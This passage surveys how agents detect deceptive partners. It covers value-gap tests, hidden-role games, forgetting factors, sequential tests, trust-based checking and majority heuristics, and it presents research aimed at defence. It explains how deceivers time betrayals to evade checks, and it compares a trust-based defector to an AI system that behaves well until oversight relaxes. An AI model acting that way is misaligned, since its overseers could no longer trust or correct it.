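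5. The receiver's belief in the partner starts at 1, which means full trust, as there is no evidence against the partner yet. After *t* steps, a match raises the belief by *s* × matches/*t*, and a mismatch lowers it by *s* × mismatches/*t*, where *s* is a step size.

Suppose the partner reports uncovered rooms to the east and north. The receiver values going east at 10, north at 9.5 and back west at 6, and the threshold is 1. The receiver counts going north as a match because its value is only 0.5 below the best option, but counts going west as a mismatch because its value is 4 below.

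The gap is closely related to inverse planning. For a noisily rational agent, the best action is exp(β × gap) times as likely as the action the receiver saw. In the junction example, the gap for going north under the stated goal is 0.85, and exp(0.85) is about 2.3, which is 0.7 divided by 0.3. A threshold on the gap therefore limits how improbable an action may be, relative to the best one, if the partner has the stated goal. The receiver does not have to guess a hidden goal, because it never calculates how probable the action would be under one. However, it would count taking the odd side passage against the partner, even though that was evidence in the partner's favour.

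In their experiments, Piazza and Behzadan used a step multiplier of 3.7 for the belief update. If that is the *s* in the formula, a mismatch at the first update (*t* = 2) lowers the belief by 1.85, from 1 to below 0. Their written algorithm has no rule to keep the belief between 0 and 1. If the program cuts it off at these limits, one early mismatch takes the receiver from full trust to none, and a match at the next step restores full trust. Some trust remains after a single mismatch only when mismatches make up less than about 27% of the record. For a partner with a worse record, the belief would mostly reflect its latest action, even after a long history.

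The algorithms also define a match in two ways. The threshold determines whether an action is counted as a match, but the direction of the belief update depends on whether the partner chose exactly the action that the receiver would have chosen. Once a partner has any mismatches on record, an equally good alternative can therefore count as a match and still lower the receiver's belief.

### Results in the coverage task

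Piazza and Behzadan tried the test in the coverage task where Blumenkamp and Prorok had seen false messages emerge. They trained a cooperative team for 6 million steps, then fixed the team's policy and trained a self-interested robot for another 6 million. They evaluated the test with one self-interested robot among three cooperative ones.

The researchers compared the value-gap test with a learned message filter. At first, teams with either defence covered about the same share of the map. The cooperative robots then trained for another 6 million steps with the liar present, and they changed how they encoded their messages. The filter had been trained only on the old encoding, so it became ineffective and rejected many honest messages. The value-gap test worked as well as before because it relies on readable observations and visible actions.

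This is an advantage for a team that keeps learning, but the comparison used a weak baseline. Piazza and Behzadan's filter rejected messages whose code was larger than a limit, which is essentially the crude rule in the table above. They conclude that the more sophisticated filter would be just as rigid. That is plausible, since it also learns from a fixed set of honest messages, but this experiment did not test it.

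The researchers also had the self-interested robot send correct messages. The team did about as well as when that robot sent nothing, so most of the damage had come from the lies rather than from the presence of a selfish robot.

The value-gap test produced more false alarms than missed deceivers, and Piazza and Behzadan describe it as "prone to distrust". Part of the excess arose because each cooperative robot judged two cooperative partners and one selfish one, so it had twice as many chances to raise a false alarm as to miss a deceiver. The large step size may also have contributed.

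Whether a tendency to distrust matters depends on how much harm each type of error does, which can be roughly estimated from Blumenkamp and Prorok's returns. In the standard coverage task, the cooperative robots' return was about 4 points lower when they ignored honest partners. Listening to the lying, selfish robot lowered their return by 13 points, compared with having the same robot present but unable to send messages. In the variant where only half the map counted, the two losses were 14 and 12.7 points. These teams were larger than Piazza and Behzadan's, but the comparison suggests that a suspicious receiver would do relatively little harm in the standard task by wrongly ignoring honest partners.

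### Partners who differ without deceiving

The test assumes that the receiver and its partner have the same policy, or at least that the receiver has a copy of the partner's. Piazza and Behzadan compare this to publishing an encryption key on a shared server. The assumption is reasonable for a fleet from one manufacturer, but less so for unfamiliar agents.

Suppose one robot sweeps rooms clockwise and another anticlockwise, and both work equally fast. The clockwise robot's value function estimates the reward it would collect by continuing in its own way, so it rates many of its partner's moves as wasted time. The clockwise robot records these moves as mismatches with the partner's stated goal, and its trust falls although the partner has done nothing wrong.

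A less skilled partner runs the same risk. A lower β allows for some mistakes, but only if they are independent of each other. For example, a robot that doesn't know a storeroom is locked might walk ten steps toward it, which the receiver knows is the wrong direction. The robot made a single mistake when it planned its route, but each step is treated as a separate one. If each step has probability 0.3, the whole walk has a probability of about 6 in a million, and the receiver will look for another explanation.

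Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model planning mistakes. Their agents plan for a while, act, and then plan again, and the observer infers the goal and the plan together. The method recovered goals even from paths with failures and backtracking, and was more accurate than methods based on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates mistaken goals, plans and actions, and points out that the noisily rational model covers only mistaken actions. In *AutoToM* (2025), the observer proposes a model of the agent and adjusts it, instead of fixing one in advance. A receiver that used these methods should raise fewer false alarms over honest failures, but with enough freedom to assume mistakes, it can find an innocent explanation for almost anything.

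Research on *ad hoc teamwork*, in which agents cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination, routinely deals with differences in style but mostly assumes good faith. *ROTATE* (2025), which generates varied teammates for an agent to train with, leaves out saboteurs because its agents are not expected to meet any. It notes, however, that the same incompetent behaviour can come from very different incentives. One of its examples is a kitchen robot that works well until something triggers its stop, then blocks the kitchen so that nobody can finish a dish. A teammate who sees only the blocked kitchen would have trouble telling this from sabotage.

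Some partners simply have different goals. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of work on ad hoc teamwork assumes that everyone shares one reward, although people's goals usually overlap only partly. A partner that never claimed to be working for the team would fail the value-gap test without having deceived anyone. The receiver should then stop expecting cooperation but could still believe the partner's reports about matters where their interests coincide.

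Some recent detectors do not need a shared policy because they learn what suspicious behaviour looks like. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, studied simulated traffic lights that share information. The detector combined patterns in each light's situations and actions with statistics on how much the others relied on its messages. Results are given as AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad agent above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. With 25 lights, the combined detector reached 0.843 when the attack flipped the observations of 10% of them. With 100 lights, it reached 0.982 both for lights stuck on one action and for a coordinated attack. Flipped observations and stuck actions are closer to faults than to learned lies. Murimi cautions that a detector needs separate tests for each type of attack.

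If the partner is a language model, an investigator may be able to examine its internal activations. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes agents with a deceptive persona that promised to cooperate in 1,261 rounds. In 25 of these rounds, the agent intended to keep its promise, but a random error reversed its move. A classifier that read the model's activations separated these accidents from the planned lies perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, while one that read only the messages reached 0.65. This indicates that a partner's activations can contain the information needed to tell an accident from a lie even when its messages contain little of it. The small number of accidents calls for some caution, and a receiver will rarely have access to a stranger's activations.

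Language models can also act as the judge, but *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) warns that their systematic biases can lead them to misjudge another agent's intentions.

### Reports chosen to fit the action

The receiver in the value-gap test judges the partner's action against the situation the partner has described. This is probably why the test works on the coverage robot. Selfish and cooperative robots both head for uncovered cells, so their movements alone may differ little. But a selfish robot that reports a false map while moving according to the true one will often act in ways that make no sense on the map it reported.

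A more careful liar could avoid this. Suppose there are uncovered rooms east and west of a robot, and it wants all of them. It falsely reports that the west is finished, then goes east. East is the best move on the reported map, so the receiver counts a match. The others stay away from the west, and the robot can return for those rooms later. The robot's move might even fit the reported map better than the true one, where the two directions could be equally good.

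One remedy is to check the report against other evidence before using it to judge the action. *SafeCoop* (2025) does this for vehicles that share descriptions of the road. It compares a sender's message with what the receiving vehicle can see, allowing for differences in viewpoint. It also compares the message with other vehicles' messages and with the sender's previous one. A robot that could see into the western rooms would catch the lie this way. If no receiver can see into them, only other advisers' reports are left to check against, and *SafeCoop* acknowledges that one of the attacks it studies can get past a comparison with the majority.

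Another remedy is to infer what the partner believes instead of accepting what it reports. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) extends inverse planning to goals and beliefs together. Leaving aside uncertainty about the world itself, the calculation is

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × P(actions | goal, beliefs)

The method was designed for learning from others, but a receiver could use it to compare the beliefs that best explain a partner's actions with the beliefs the partner states. This comes close to Ward and colleagues' definition, by which an agent believes whatever it acts on. The receiver would miss the lie about the west as long as the robot kept going east. When the robot turned back to the rooms it had called finished, its actions would suggest a belief that contradicted its report. The receiver has to keep old reports to notice this, because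 the value-gap test compares each action only with the latest report. By the time the robot turns back, it may also have gained most of the lie's benefit.

### Partners with hidden roles

So far the deceiver has lied in its messages but has otherwise acted as its real goal required. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents to disguise their actions as well. Their game, Rescue the General, has no messages. Four blue players must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. Blue players see only nearby tiles and do not know anybody else's role, so they have to judge from behaviour whom they can safely work with.

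The red player earned a bonus for actions that made its true role seem less likely. It estimated how probable others would consider its action for a red player, then divided this by the action's average probability across all three roles, weighted by how likely others thought each role was. The bonus was the negative logarithm of this ratio, which is the factor by which an observer's belief in the true role changes.

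In the junction example, the receiver gives the hidden goal a probability of 10%. If the partner goes east, the factor is 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 0.60, and the bonus is 0.52. If it goes north, the factor is 1.82 and the bonus is −0.60. An agent trained on this bonus will go east more often than its hidden goal alone would lead it to. The receiver's estimate of 0.4 for how often such an agent goes east is then too low, so going east is weaker evidence of good faith than the ratio of 1.75 suggests.

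Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.707 to the true roles when trained against ordinary red players, and 0.617 when trained against red players that had the bonus. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who ignored behaviour and only counted how many players each team had would score 0.659. They conclude that the deceivers left the blue players worse off than if they had observed nothing. The averages point that way, but each condition had only four training runs, and the wide 95% intervals (0.637 to 0.777 and 0.537 to 0.697) overlap and both contain 0.659.

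The disguise raised the red player's average score only modestly, from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10. Blue players took longer to learn a winning strategy but eventually did. Without the bonus, the red players didn't learn to disguise themselves, unlike the coverage robot, which learned to lie with no reward for lying. The green player did become more deceptive without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red players began to imitate green ones, the green player had to avoid looking green so that blue players wouldn't attack it.

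The difference may arise partly because misleading actions take more effort than misleading messages. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) makes this point about vehicles that try to conceal their destination. A vehicle that feints towards the wrong place uses time and energy and still has to reach the right one, whereas a false signal on a computer network takes little effort to send. The paper also criticises earlier models for assuming that the deceiver knows exactly how the observer draws its conclusions, and treats the encounter as a game in which each side has to take the other into account.

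Observers can also learn from experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that classical goal recognition assumes near-optimal behaviour and usually covers a single encounter. It replaces the fixed observer with a neural network that adapts from one encounter to the next. A feint that works on the first trip may then reveal the vehicle's destination on the tenth, if the observer eventually finds out where the vehicle went each time.

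## Updating trust over time and deciding when to check

Suppose a partner keeps its first 40 offers and then breaks the next 10. The beta estimate of the chance that it keeps its next offer is still 41/52, or 0.79. In Schillo's game, a receiver gains by playing as long as this figure is above 1/3, so it would still play after 80 broken offers in a row.

The average is this slow because it treats all the offers as samples of one fixed rate. But an adviser may change because its incentives change, because someone has taken it over, or because it planned to from the start. The receiver then has to decide how much to rely on its old evidence and, if checking takes time or money, how often to check.

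### Forgetting old evidence

Jøsang and Ismail give old evidence less weight by means of a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. Each round, the receiver multiplies both of its counts by λ before adding the latest result:

r ← λr + 1 and s ← λs after a kept offer

r ← λr and s ← λs + 1 after a broken one

With λ = 0.9, the 40 kept offers in the example now count as 3.4 and the 10 broken ones as 6.5. The beta average is 4.4/11.9, or 0.37, and two more broken offers would take it below 1/3.

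*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) still uses this idea in a reputation system for AI agents, but discounts evidence by the time elapsed instead of by the round. The score of a partner nobody deals with therefore drifts back to 1/2, the score of a stranger. This would let the outcasts in Schillo's society recover a neutral score, but a deceiver could do the same by waiting.

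Forgetting limits the receiver's confidence even when the partner is honest. With λ = 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … never add up to more than 10, so the receiver can never be surer than someone who has seen ten rounds. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (2009), ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone put the limit at eight rounds, but their formula gives ten. A partner that has never broken an offer cannot score above 11/12, or 0.92.

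The discounted average is also noisier than the plain one. If a partner always keeps 80% of its offers, chance typically moves the plain average by about 0.04 in either direction after 100 rounds and by about 0.01 after 1,000. The discounted average still moves by about 0.08, however long the partnership lasts. A smaller discount factor makes the estimate noisier still. With λ = 0.5, a single broken offer after five kept ones lowers the discounted average from 0.75 to just under 0.5, while the plain average falls only from 0.86 to 0.75.

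When a receiver discounts old evidence quickly, a partner can also regain its trust quickly. If the partner in the example starts keeping its offers again, its discounted average rises from 0.37 to 0.73 in ten rounds and to 0.85 in twenty. By then the ten broken offers together weigh less than one new offer. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015) describes how an attacker can exploit this. A trust model has to let partners recover from temporary errors, so an attacker that alternates between good and bad behaviour can pass off its attacks as errors. For example, with λ = 0.9, a partner that breaks every tenth offer never scores below 0.79, and its score is back to 0.87 just before it breaks the next one.

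*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends comparing short-term with long-term behaviour and keeping the score's whole history as well as its current value. In the first example, the receiver would notice a recent change from the gap between 0.37 and 0.79, and could check the stored history to see whether such drops keep happening.

How much a trust model should forget depends on how often partners change. ElSalamouny and colleagues calculated the error of the discounted average for a partner that switches between four hidden states, in which it behaves well 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. When the partner was more likely to switch than to stay in the same state, the best policy was to forget almost nothing, because recent rounds were a poor guide to the next one. When the partner never switched, forgetting only discarded useful evidence.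 Forgetting helped when the partner changed occasionally, but the error depended heavily on the discount factor λ. One rule of thumb sets λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of rounds over which behaviour stays roughly constant, but it doesn't include a method for estimating m.

### How long a sequential test takes

A receiver that wants to decide whether to drop a partner, rather than keep adjusting a score, can use a *sequential test*. It updates the odds that the partner is deceptive after every action and stops once they pass a preset limit. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory in the 1940s.

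At the junction described earlier, a partner goes east with probability 0.7 under its stated goal and 0.4 under the hidden one. Suppose the receiver starts with even odds and will drop the partner once it is 95% sure of the hidden goal, which means odds of 19 to 1. Each step north doubles the odds of the hidden goal (0.6/0.3), and each step east multiplies them by 0.57 (0.4/0.7). Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions:

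- a step north adds ln 2, or 0.693
- a step east subtracts 0.560
- the limit is ln 19, or 2.944

A partner with the hidden goal goes north in 60% of rounds, so the total grows on average by

0.6 × 0.693 − 0.4 × 0.560 = 0.192 per round

and reaches the limit after about 2.944/0.192, or 15 rounds. The exact average is a round or two higher, because the last step usually overshoots. Individual cases vary a lot. Five steps north in a row are enough, and about one such partner in 13 will begin that way. But the standard deviation is about 12 rounds, so a few partners will go undetected for 40 rounds or more.

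The wait grows quickly as the two goals become harder to tell apart. Here the probability of going east under the stated goal is always 0.7:

| Probability of going east under the hidden goal | Average growth per round | Rounds to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.192 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 0.087 | 34 |
| 0.60 | 0.023 | 130 |
| 0.65 | 0.006 | 509 |

When the difference between how a partner acts and what its stated goal requires is small, halving it roughly quadruples the time needed to detect deception. A deceiver can therefore delay detection by acting almost as its stated goal requires, but it then does less for its hidden goal.

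A receiver that starts with only a 10% suspicion needs about 27 rounds instead of 15. With a limit of 99%, a receiver starting from even odds needs about 24 rounds, but honest partners are better protected. If the starting odds are even and the probabilities are correct, a receiver with a limit of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) will wrongly flag at most one honest partner in 19, however long it watches. A limit of 99% (99 to 1) lowers that maximum to one in 99.

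These figures all assume that the partner had the hidden goal from the start. If it first follows its stated goal for 100 rounds, it builds up enough evidence in its favour to then follow the hidden goal for about 111 rounds before the receiver reaches 95%. The receiver can prevent this by never letting the running total fall below zero, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). It would then notice the change in about 15 rounds on average. However, every honest partner would also eventually trigger an alarm, in this example after roughly 160 rounds.

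### Tracking how fast an adviser changes

A receiver with a fixed forgetting factor has to guess in advance how quickly its partners' reliability will change. A *hierarchical* model estimates this as it goes along, by tracking both how reliable an adviser is now and how fast that reliability is changing.

Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, tested whether people do this. Their model has three levels. At the bottom is the latest piece of advice, which is right or wrong. Above it is the adviser's present tendency *x* to give correct advice, so that

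P(advice is correct) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The top level is the *volatility* *v* of the adviser's intentions. Between rounds, *x* takes a random step with variance exp(κv + ω), where κ sets how strongly *v* affects the variance and ω is a baseline. When advice repeatedly contradicts the receiver's expectations, the receiver raises its estimate of *v*. It then expects larger steps and gives more weight to the newest evidence.

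The effect is easiest to see in the simpler learning rule that the researchers used for comparison:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for correct advice and 0 for wrong advice. If the receiver's trust in an adviser is 0.9, one piece of wrong advice lowers it to 0.81 with a learning rate of 0.1, or to 0.54 with a rate of 0.4. A fixed rate of 0.1 has much the same effect as a forgetting factor of 0.9. The hierarchical model changes the rate from round to round.

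The experiment used 16 pairs of men. In each of 192 rounds, one man, the player, predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which gave one colour a 55%, 65% or 75% chance. The other man, the adviser, got a hint that was right 80% of the time and held up a blue or green card. The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost a point for each wrong or missed one.

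Both men could earn bonuses, but for different final scores. The player earned 10 extra Swiss francs for finishing above 65 points and 20 for finishing above 115. The adviser earned 20 francs if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and 10 if the player finished between 95 and 110. So the adviser had reason to help until the player reached 35 points, and then to mislead him. If the player passed 50 points anyway, the adviser had reason to help him again until he reached 95. The player knew that the adviser had his own incentives and might change his intentions, but didn't know the adviser's bonus ranges.

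Nine advisers followed this pattern. Their advice was correct in 74% of rounds, an average that doesn't show when they switched between helping and misleading. Four others helped throughout because they thought it fair that both should earn a bonus, and they were right 85% of the time. The remaining three tried to confuse the player from the start. Their advice was right 56% of the time, and they were the only advisers to earn the 20 francs. If an adviser had always held up the wrong card, the player could have done the opposite, but that doesn't work when the advice is right about half the time.

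Diaconescu and colleagues fitted 12 models to the players' choices. The models differed in how players learned, whether they used the advice, the pie chart or both, and whether their choices became less consistent when the adviser seemed changeable. In the best model, players learned hierarchically, used both sources and chose less consistently when the adviser seemed changeable. The analysis gave a probability of over 99% that this model is more common in the population than any of the other 11. On average, the players gave the advice a weight of 0.39 and the pie chart 0.61. With the three confusing advisers, the weight of the advice fell to 0.19.

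In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his cards from six decks, each of which was right either 80% or 20% of the time. The hierarchical learning model again fitted best, so people seem to track changes in reliability even when nobody intends them. But the players gave this advice less weight (0.28), and their predictions were right only 64% of the time, compared with 73% in the main task. Always choosing the more likely colour on the pie chart would have been right 65% of the time. The players could see which deck each card came from, so they missed a good source of information.

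The comparison shows which of the 12 models best describes these players, but not whether hierarchical learners make better decisions than people who learn at a well-chosen fixed rate. The sample was also small, with only 16 men. The researchers acknowledge that the models leave out what the player thinks the adviser expects him to do.

In a follow-up study, Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026, *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*) distinguish volatility, a change in the adviser's strategy, from noise within one strategy, such as being honest 60% instead of 80% of the time. A receiver should learn faster from an adviser whose strategy is changing and more slowly from one whose advice is only noisy. The 43 volunteers received advice recorded in the earlier experiment, with a long changeable phase between two stable, helpful ones. Because the recordings came from real advisers, the researchers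 could not vary volatility and noise independently.

The best-fitting model in this study was hierarchical. In it, each person's estimate of volatility kept drifting towards a personal baseline, whatever the adviser did. People with a low baseline would tend to explain away the first signs that an adviser had changed, while people with a high baseline would keep expecting a steady adviser to change.

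### Trust as reduced checking

The players in these experiments learned the outcome of every round for free. Elsewhere, a receiver may have to inspect a storeroom or redo a calculation to find out whether the advice was good. If V is the adviser's trustworthiness, checking before acting pays for itself in the current round when

(1 − V) × loss from acting on bad advice > cost of the check

If bad advice would cost 4 points and a check costs 1, the receiver should check as long as V is below 0.75.

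But each check also adds to the adviser's record, so a receiver who stops checking learns nothing more about the adviser. A forgetting factor can correct for this if it also applies in unchecked rounds. With λ = 0.9, an adviser with a long perfect record has a score of 0.92. If the receiver stops checking, the score drifts back towards 1/2 and after 16 rounds falls below 0.75, where checking becomes worthwhile again.

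Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, treat the reduction in checking as the definition of trust. In their model, pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for about 50 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round and mutual defection earns nothing. A player who defects alone gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Finding out what the partner did costs 0.25 points. There are five strategies:

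- Two never check. One always cooperates and the other always defects.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first, then copies the partner's previous move, so it has to check every round.
- The *trust-based cooperator* starts like tit-for-tat. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates without looking and checks only with probability *p*. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
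- The *trust-based defector* cooperates until its partner should have come to trust it, then always defects.

Two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 points each over 50 rounds, because checking costs them 12.5. With *p* = 0.25, two trust-based cooperators earn about 46. The danger is that their partner may be a trust-based defector. Han and colleagues' formulas give the following totals against a trust-based cooperator:

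| Probability of a check (*p*) | Partner keeps cooperating in the same way | Partner exploits the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.3 | 10.3 |
| 4% | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| 1% | 49.1 | 77.5 |

When *p*, the chance of checking in each round, is 25%, a defector goes undetected for only four rounds on average and then loses the benefit of cooperation for the rest of the game. Exploitation scores higher than cooperation when *p* falls below about 3.5%. The benefit of checking less is small by comparison, since lowering *p* from 25% to 1% earns two honest partners fewer than 3 extra points each.

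Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 agents who tended to copy whoever earned more. With *p* = 0.25, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy as long as each check deducted no more than about 0.3 points. When the deduction was larger, agents that always defected took over. An intermediate rate of checking worked best, because frequent checks used up too many points and rare ones let the trust-based defectors spread. If the deduction was small and the cooperators rarely checked, adding the two trust-based strategies made the population less cooperative.

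In games of about 20 rounds, trust-based cooperation did best when the stakes were moderate. When they were very low, checking wasn't worthwhile and agents that always defected prevailed. When they were a thousand times the normal level, the trust-based defectors dominated, because 20 rounds were too few to make up for one successful betrayal. Longer games favoured trust over a wider range of stakes.

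These results assume that a check always reveals the truth, which helps the receiver. But they also assume that the defector knows exactly when its partner stops checking every round, which the researchers call the worst case for trust.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and to players who sometimes make the wrong move by mistake. Trust-based cooperation was common in all the games, but it didn't always make the population more cooperative. It helped most where the temptation to defect was strong. In the stag hunt, it made little difference as long as nobody made mistakes, because agents that always cooperated could do well without giving up any of their payoff to check on partners.

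Trust had a second advantage when players made mistakes. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players can set off a long series of retaliations, but a trust-based cooperator doesn't notice mistakes in rounds it doesn't check. If a partner makes the wrong move 2% of the time, a receiver who checks every round has a 61% chance of seeing at least one mistake in 47 rounds. The chance falls to 21% if the receiver checks each round with probability *p* = 0.25. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategy raised cooperation most at error rates of 2 to 3%.

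When players could make mistakes, checking less often by lowering *p* from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the stag hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where a partner has more to gain from a betrayal. The model has no way to rebuild lost trust. Perret and colleagues note that allowing this could increase cooperation in the long run but could also give exploiters another chance. They compare the trust-based defector to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

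### Language models that pay to check

*Trust Between AI Agents* measures trust in the same way, with language models as the receivers. Four agents are locked in a room, and each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. To escape, one of them must volunteer a password made up of all four answers. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

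Three of the agents ran on the same language model. The fourth was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. To separate trust from general caution, the experiment compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. These are the average numbers of checks per game when the scripted partner was always right:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Change |
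|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% |

The models reacted differently to a failure. After the scripted partner gave one wrong answer in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that partner, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also singled it out. The two Claude models divided their checks among their teammates much as before, so they also checked teammates who had never made a mistake.

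The timing of failures mattered more than their number. When the partner failed in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner. When the partner failed in games 1 and 5, it aimed 24%, although one of the failures was more recent. A receiver with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would instead give more weight to the failures in games 1 and 5. By the eleventh game, their combined weight would be 0.88, compared with 0.74 for failures in games 1 and 2. According to the paper, the difference arises because the models carry their trust from game to game as a short written summary, and two failures in a row are more likely to produce a summary that the partner is unreliable.

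GPT-5.1 scored highest in all six scenarios, which ranged from no failures to three in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never formed trust, scored lowest in all of them. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.80 coins per agent per game and Flash averaged 0.86. Across the scenarios with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths occurred because nobody volunteered, and 1% because of a wrong password.

More trust did not always mean a higher score. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checks by a smaller share than either Claude model, because it had checked little to begin with, yet it outscored both with 3.44. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 with a reliable partner but 1.92 when the partner failed in the first two games, while Claude Sonnet went from 3.08 to 2.71. Flash's results are also partly due to the rules, which penalize a team for hesitating. Flash may have hesitated because it didn't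 trust its teammates, or it may have checked too much and volunteered too little because it was a weaker model. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with five to ten runs per condition, small differences in score mean little.

The scripted partner was also faulty rather than deceptive. It followed its schedule whether or not anybody was checking, so a model that had almost stopped checking ran no extra risk of betrayal. A partner that defects once it is trusted would have waited until the checks had almost stopped. GPT-5.1, which made fewer than one check in two games, would have given such a partner the most opportunity to defect.

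## Why agreement among advisers is a poor guide

A receiver with several advisers can compare their reports with one another instead of checking them. If four robots report that a storeroom is covered and a fifth reports that it isn't, the receiver believes the four and trusts the fifth a little less. This shortcut is called the *social-consistency heuristic*: the receiver trusts an adviser because it agrees with the other advisers or behaves like the rest of the group.

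Agreement among advisers can be excellent evidence that an answer is right, but only if the advisers are usually right and their errors are largely independent. Suppose each adviser answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of five is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority becomes ever more accurate as more such advisers join. But if each adviser is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, which is worse than a single adviser. And if all eleven repeat what they heard from one source, their unanimous answer is no more accurate than that source.

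The heuristic has several common forms, and each needs a different condition:

| Form | What the receiver relies on | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | The answer most advisers give | Advisers are right more often than not, and their errors are independent |
| **Mean** | The average of the advisers' figures | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
| **Median** | The middle figure | More than half of the figures are honest |
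| **Hearsay** | What witnesses report about a partner | Witnesses are honest, and no event counts twice |
| **Confirmation** | Advisers who agree with the receiver | The receiver's starting belief is sound |

An adviser's agreement with the receiver is some evidence of competence, but judging advisers by agreement ranks one who repeats the receiver's opinion above one who is always right. If the receiver is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, an adviser who is always right will agree with it 80% of the time, one who guesses will agree 50% of the time, and one who repeats its opinion will agree 100% of the time. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, call advisers *sycophantic* if they reward whatever confirms the receiver's beliefs or preferences, regardless of the truth.

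### Witnesses who saw the same events

Hearsay can mislead even when every witness tells the truth. In an example from Schillo, a partner has been honest in 6 of 14 rounds, or 43%. Two witnesses each saw all six honest rounds and a different four of the eight dishonest ones. Each truthfully reports that the partner was honest in 6 of 10 rounds, or 60%, so the average of their reports is also 60%.

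Adding up the witnesses' counts does not help, because it counts the six honest rounds twice. The receiver would get 12 honest rounds out of 20, a beta average of 0.59, when the 14 real rounds give 0.44. It would also overestimate how much evidence it had. The error can also go the other way. If both witnesses had seen all eight dishonest rounds and a different three of the honest ones, each would have reported 3 out of 11, or 27%, when the true rate was 6 out of 14, or 43%.

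Schillo proposes that witnesses say which rounds they saw, so that the receiver can count each round once. This requires witnesses to pass on their observations rather than a summary score. Schillo criticises several earlier systems for ignoring the overlap in what witnesses saw, because this can cause errors too large for even a very sophisticated learning algorithm to make up for.

Another common shortcut is to multiply the receiver's trust in a witness by the figure the witness reports. If the receiver trusts witness B 70%, and B says that C keeps 70% of its offers, the product is 49%. Schillo rejects this because it treats B's statement as independent of B's honesty, and if the two were independent, there would be no reason to consider B's honesty at all. The multiplication also assumes that C never keeps an offer if B is lying. If the receiver would instead expect C to keep half its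 offers when B's report is worthless, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 64%.

### Witnesses who hold back good reports

In Schillo's model, witnesses sometimes hide good reports about agents that compete with them for partners, but they never invent bad reports. A witness that invented one would have to say which round it was about, and the receiver might have watched that round.

Let *e* be the number of honest rounds the witness reports, *k* the number it keeps to itself, and *p* the probability that it passes on any one of them. The witness saw *k* + *e* honest rounds and on average hides a share 1 − *p* of them:

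k = (k + e)(1 − p), and therefore k = e/p − e

Suppose a witness reports two honest rounds and four dishonest ones, and usually reports half of the partner's honest rounds. The formula gives k = 2, so the receiver adds two honest rounds and estimates that the partner was honest in four rounds out of eight, or 50%, instead of two out of six, or 33%.

If the witness reports no honest rounds, the formula gives zero whatever *p* is. Schillo then estimates the number of honest rounds as k = ln(½)/ln(1 − p), which can give strange results. With *p* = 0.1, *k* is about 6.6, so a receiver told of four dishonest rounds and no honest ones would conclude that the partner was honest 62% of the time. This happens because the calculation treats every possible number of hidden rounds as equally likely beforehand, so silence from a very secretive witness counts strongly in the partner's favour.

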